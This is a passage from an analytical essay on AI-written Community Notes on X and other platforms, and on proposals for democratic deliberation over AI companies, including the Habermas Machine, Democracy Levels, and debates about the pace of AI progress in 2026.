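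Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether there was enough to justify a note, and published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones.

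Much of that gap may be due to timing. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the algorithm's penalty on large scores lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18), but the share of notes that would have been shown did not differ significantly between the two groups.

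Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes do better with raters across the political spectrum, but their figures show a much smaller advantage on the right. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral raters, almost as much higher among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Extra approval from the left and centre helps a note less than approval from everyone, because the algorithm can attribute part of that extra approval to raters' viewpoints. Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced, and the AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist.

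AI writers have quickly become a large part of the system. Indicator, whose *AI Community Notes tracker* follows their share of notes on X, has reported that eight AI bots write half of the notes. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms. She writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes.

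AI can write Community Notes, but people still decide which notes appear. In *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, the designers at X, treat raters' attention as the scarce resource. AI writers must qualify for admission, their quotas depend on how often their notes succeed, and filters discard weak drafts before anyone rates them. Based on a June 2026 evaluation, Miller and colleagues conclude that AI notes add to and complement human contributions.

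The ratings can remain independent even if the notes do not. A handful of bots may share the same blind spots, whereas a thousand volunteers make different mistakes, and raters can only choose among the notes they are shown. AI writers trained on ratings also learn what raters approve of, which is usually but may not always be what is true. A rater who checks a note by asking a similar AI model would add little independent judgement, and the published formula would count that rating like any other.

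X's ownership of the leading bots is a separate concern, because the company that runs the rating system now also writes many of the notes being rated. Raters can reject the bots' notes, and the bots can write only about posts that users have flagged. But if human authors keep leaving, X's bots will increasingly determine which corrections are available to rate.

### Other platforms, and what the test leaves open

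Meta, TikTok and YouTube have tried versions of Community Notes. TikTok's version, called Footnotes, had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. Meta launched its own in the United States in March 2025. By an early count, it had 70,000 contributors and about 15,000 notes, of which Meta published around 6%. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, its system applies the same principle and ignores a contributor's ratings until they have made ten.

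Coverage on Meta also seems thin. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Meta was nonetheless starting tests in Spanish-speaking Latin America that September. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, reported that contributors corrected politicians in the American midterms two months later, but that some of their notes were not fact-checks.

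Community Notes tests bridging as a filter for fact-checks, which is an easier job than ranking a feed. X can reject nine notes in ten because a post without a note looks normal. A feed has to fill every position, so it must also rank posts that bridge nothing. Volunteers on Community Notes also rate directly whether a note is helpful, while feed ranking relies mostly on likes and clicks. The studies of Community Notes measured belief in claims, sharing and perceived helpfulness, but not whether opponents came to understand or trust each other, which is how Ovadya and Thorburn define bridging.

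The system also exists only as long as its owner wants it. *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (Campbell, 2026) reports Musk's July 2026 statement that X would message users about posts that receive a note, which might reach some of the people who saw a post before its correction. Meta used the same power to remove a check in 2025, when it replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes. None of its five Community Forums had considered whether it should. Volunteers now choose which notes appear, but Meta can end their programme in the same way. X publishes its code and data, so outsiders can at least study how its rule works. Truong and colleagues could not run the same tests on Meta or TikTok, because neither company gives researchers access to its algorithm or data.

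## Deliberation at the speed of AI, 2023–2026

Ovadya extended platform democracy to AI companies in October 2023, in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*. The essay describes two ways that advances in AI could end badly. In "autocratic centralization", a few companies or authoritarian governments control extremely powerful systems on their own. In "ungovernable decentralization", everyone has unrestricted access to such systems, and somebody uses them to do irreversible harm. Avoiding one danger can increase the other. For example, a company that lets anyone download its model gives up some power, but can't recall the model if people remove the safeguards.

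Ovadya's alternative is to centralise some powers and spread others, both under democratic control, with the help of four innovations. Representative deliberation, the method behind citizens' assemblies, and platform democracy come from the earlier work. The third is "democracy-as-a-service", in which specialist organisations run these processes for governments and companies, which builds expertise and keeps the company at arm's length from the process. The fourth is AI augmentation, in which AI helps translate, summarise, facilitate or draft statements of common ground while people still make the decisions.

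### The argument about pace

The essay's argument about speed can be reconstructed in six steps:

1. Decisions about powerful AI affect everyone, but the companies and governments that now make them have reasons to serve themselves.
2. Representative deliberation can give any population informed and legitimate answers to hard questions.
3. Deliberation as practised today is too slow, costly and local to deal with AI.
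4. AI augmentation and democracy-as-a-service can make it faster, cheaper and international.
5. Governments and companies invest in it quickly and give it real power.
6. Therefore, the public's ability to govern AI can grow along with AI.

Step 5 is a condition rather than a prediction, so if deliberation has fallen behind after little investment, that doesn't refute the argument. Ovadya admitted in 2023 that AI was advancing "far faster" than democratic innovation, and wanted governments to set up dedicated funds and companies to set money aside in advance. The argument fails if AI can't speed up the slowest parts of deliberation (step 4), and it has no practical use if powerful people won't meet the condition. Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation acknowledges this second problem, saying that rapid action requires politicians and companies to make decisions they have structural incentives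 to avoid.

### What AI adds to a deliberation

The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system presents the one with the best predicted rankings. Members then criticise it and the model revises it. The tests involved more than 5,000 people in Britain, and the resulting statements were not binding. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

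In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2025), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali review similar projects. One of them, Generative Social Choice, used GPT-4 both to write new statements and to predict who would support them. It aimed to produce a short list that included a statement for every sufficiently large group with a shared view. In one test, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

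Another project used the Remesh platform. Participants voted on each other's statements, and a language model turned the least divisive ones into draft policies. Facilitators then chose among the drafts, experts refined them, and the public voted on the result. This is close to what Ovadya means by AI augmentation, because people made the final decision. Other researchers have gone further and trained models to predict a person's political choices, so that the models might take part in collective decisions on that person's behalf.

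Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions, mainly because people who lose a vote need a reason to accept the result. Anyone can check a majority vote by counting, but not how a language model arrived at a consensus statement, and a second run may produce a different one. When the stakes are high, somebody will also try to manipulate the model. Lazar and Manuali suspect that the experiments went well partly because the participants had little at stake and came ready to compromise.

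Ovadya partly addresses this with his rule that people make the decisions. If an assembly votes on a draft, the losing side can check the count regardless of who wrote the draft. But members can't vote for an option that the model left out. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that language models identify common opinions better than rare ones, so a summary could omit the views of the few people a policy would seriously harm. An AI company that supplied the model would also be summarising the evidence about itself, a conflict of interest like X's with its note-writing bots. Ovadya agrees that using AI to govern AI calls for caution, but thinks it may be necessary for governance to keep up.

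They also disagree about what holds deliberation back. Ovadya names the cost and training of skilled facilitators as one of the biggest obstacles, and AI might reduce it. Lazar and Manuali think people's unwillingness to take part matters more, and the 4% median acceptance rate for assembly invitations supports their view. An AI facilitator can't make people accept an invitation, but the money it saves could help pay them to take part.

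Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about AI outside formal decisions, for instance in re-ranking social media feeds to discourage polarisation. They therefore accept something close to Ovadya's bridging proposal but reject much of the case for AI in assemblies.

### How much power the companies gave up

AI companies began their own experiments in 2023. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for judging such efforts, the Democracy Levels, based on how much power an organisation has handed over. The scale is partly inspired by the one for self-driving cars. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people.

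| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | Informs the company, which chooses the question and the timing | The company interprets recommendations as it likes |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision | The rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The rules take effect unless they prove infeasible |
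| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and binds the company | A new model's planned deployment could trigger a fresh decision |
| L5 | Also governs when and how such processes happen, under checks and balances | Democratic bodies decide when to reopen the rules |

In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic merged duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place this at L1, because Anthropic made no prior commitment about what it would accept. Meta's forums on AI are also at L1. In the 2021 paper's hypothetical, Zuckerberg promises to adopt whatever wins 70% of an assembly's vote, which would be L3 on the same scale.

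A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but it wasn't designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, the company's ability to bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it. They warn that giving more power to a poor process could bind a company to a bad decision.

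OpenAI funded ten projects on democratic input in 2023, with Ovadya as an adviser. One of them, Recursive Public, used Polis and language-model summaries to let participants set priorities for AI policy, and then to develop guidelines on one of them. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared the answers with its written rules, and adopted some changes. OpenAI chose which changes to adopt, so this too was L1 at most.

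OpenAI said in its call for the 2023 projects that they were not meant to be binding, "at least for now". The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes this in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* and points out that OpenAI asked how a chatbot should treat public figures and disputed views, but not who decides when to release a new model or who gets the money. Meta's forums likewise left out how it ranks its feed.

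Farrell also objects that such a process can lend a company legitimacy without making anyone accountable. A random sample may resemble the public, but the public never authorised it to act, and its members disperse before anyone can complain to them. Ovadya and colleagues do assess accountability by asking whether outside watchdogs are strong enough to hold a company to its promises, but such watchdogs would make the company more accountable, not the members. Ovadya thinks it is an advantage that members don't face re-election, because they have no donors or party to please. Some of what Farrell wants therefore conflicts with the reason for choosing people by lot.

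The AI & Democracy Foundation now asks for more than consultation. Its *Frequently asked questions* defines the foundation's goal as a system in which "no single entity, human or AI" can concentrate power in ways that disempower everyone else. Over time, the foundation aims to help AI companies make irrevocable commitments under which high-stakes decisions would trigger public participation. Such participation would be L4 if its results were binding. The foundation's *Adoption* page also lists work for a British government research programme on building democratic accountability into AI companies' governance, and on public deliberation about safety specifications.

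A new owner or a change of mind can end any of the company processes described so far. An irrevocable commitment would address this weakness, but the foundation doesn't name a company that has made one.

### What the public should decide

Masley warns in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that even a binding process could give the public power over the wrong things.

Masley supports "pluralist" democracy, which stops people with different values from imposing them on each other, and opposes a "homogenizing" kind that looks for the majority's values and applies them to everyone. If a town that is 80% Catholic votes on every new building, its Muslims may never get a mosque. Similarly, Masley expects that AI models would become much more conservative if the public voted on their values, which may not be what many advocates of democratic AI have in mind.

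In Meta's chatbot forum, a binding vote would have imposed the majority's dislike of romantic chatbots on adults who wanted something else in private.

Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should make most choices about AI for themselves. They think the case for deciding democratically is strongest when a choice affects third parties who can't easily opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon meets that test, but a chatbot's romantic manner hardly does. Masley also accepts public control over catastrophic risks and worries about AI companies' growing power, so the two sides disagree least about the decisions that matter most for concentrated power.

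Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han object on more basic grounds, arguing that real democracy consists of organised groups struggling over power and resources, and that assemblies of disinterested individuals leave this out. An assembly disbands after it decides, whereas a union or a party can keep pressuring a company that breaks its commitments. Ovadya presents assemblies as a complement to existing institutions, and organised groups already take part in them as witnesses. These groups may need a larger role afterwards, because an assembly cannot enforce its decision.

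But organised publics can be slow. David Robinson recounts in *Voices in the Code* that American doctors, patients and donor families took about a decade to agree on an algorithm for allocating donor kidneys. If assemblies are too slow to keep up with AI, a process that takes a decade would fall even further behind.

### Pace in late 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The best outside evidence on how fast AI is moving is a study of Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times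 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Ovadya thought in 2021 that a platform assembly could take under three months. At METR's central estimate, Anthropic would make what used to be six months of progress (range 3.3 to 8.7) during a three-month assembly. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In 2023 Ovadya suggested that AI companies might hold deliberations every quarter to update their models' principles, but Cotra's extrapolation would leave time for only about four of these before superintelligence.

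Amodei now wants the law to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. A three-month assembly would just about fit into 90 days and would overrun 60 days by a month. Anthropic's own trial period is only 14 days. BNN Bloomberg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, connects this gap with competition and pressure from investors. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this 14-day wait wholly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that applying it to six generations of models would gain 84 days, about the length of one assembly.

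AI could shorten an assembly, but only up to a point. Suppose preparation takes 60 days and members then meet on four consecutive weekends, which take 23 days from the first Saturday to the last Sunday, for a total of 83 days. If AI made the preparation ten times faster, the total would fall to 29 days, but speeding up preparation further could not bring it below 23. Ovadya (2024), in *Democracy as Approximation*, concedes more generally that neither new processes nor AI can fully overcome the limits of time and attention.

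A standing assembly would help more. In his 2023 essay, Ovadya proposes holding deliberations on a regular schedule and settling the exact question just before each one begins. The shortest version of the 2021 design takes nine days, with one weekend of learning and one of deliberation, and would fit even into Anthropic's 14 days. But members would have to work ten hours on each of the four weekend days to reach the forty hours that Ovadya says deliberation often takes, and the company would then have five days to act on the result.

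Outside experts are not necessarily faster. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, also longer than a 60-day wait. Another obstacle was that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Ovadya's assemblies would have even more trouble getting such evidence because they hold their hearings in public. Members could hear it in private, but then nobody outside could judge whether their decision was reasonable.

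An assembly could avoid some of the time pressure by making rules in advance. It might decide what evidence of safety a company must produce before using a new model in its research, and leave experts to check each model against that rule. This fits the foundation's view that deliberation is mainly for questions of values, not technical ones. The rule could go out of date quickly, but the assembly could meet again to revise it while the old rule stayed in force.

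A company acting alone has a strong reason not to wait for an assembly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a company that paused for three months could lose its lead. A legal waiting period for everyone would remove much of that risk. Ovadya and colleagues had to answer the objection that democratic processes would slow AI down, but Amodei is now asking for some slowing. His proposal, however, would let a "qualified agency" lengthen the wait, not a citizens' assembly.

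Judging by their public exercises, companies also haven't made the investment Ovadya's argument depends on. Each of Meta's forums since 2022 has been smaller than the last, and none has bound the company.
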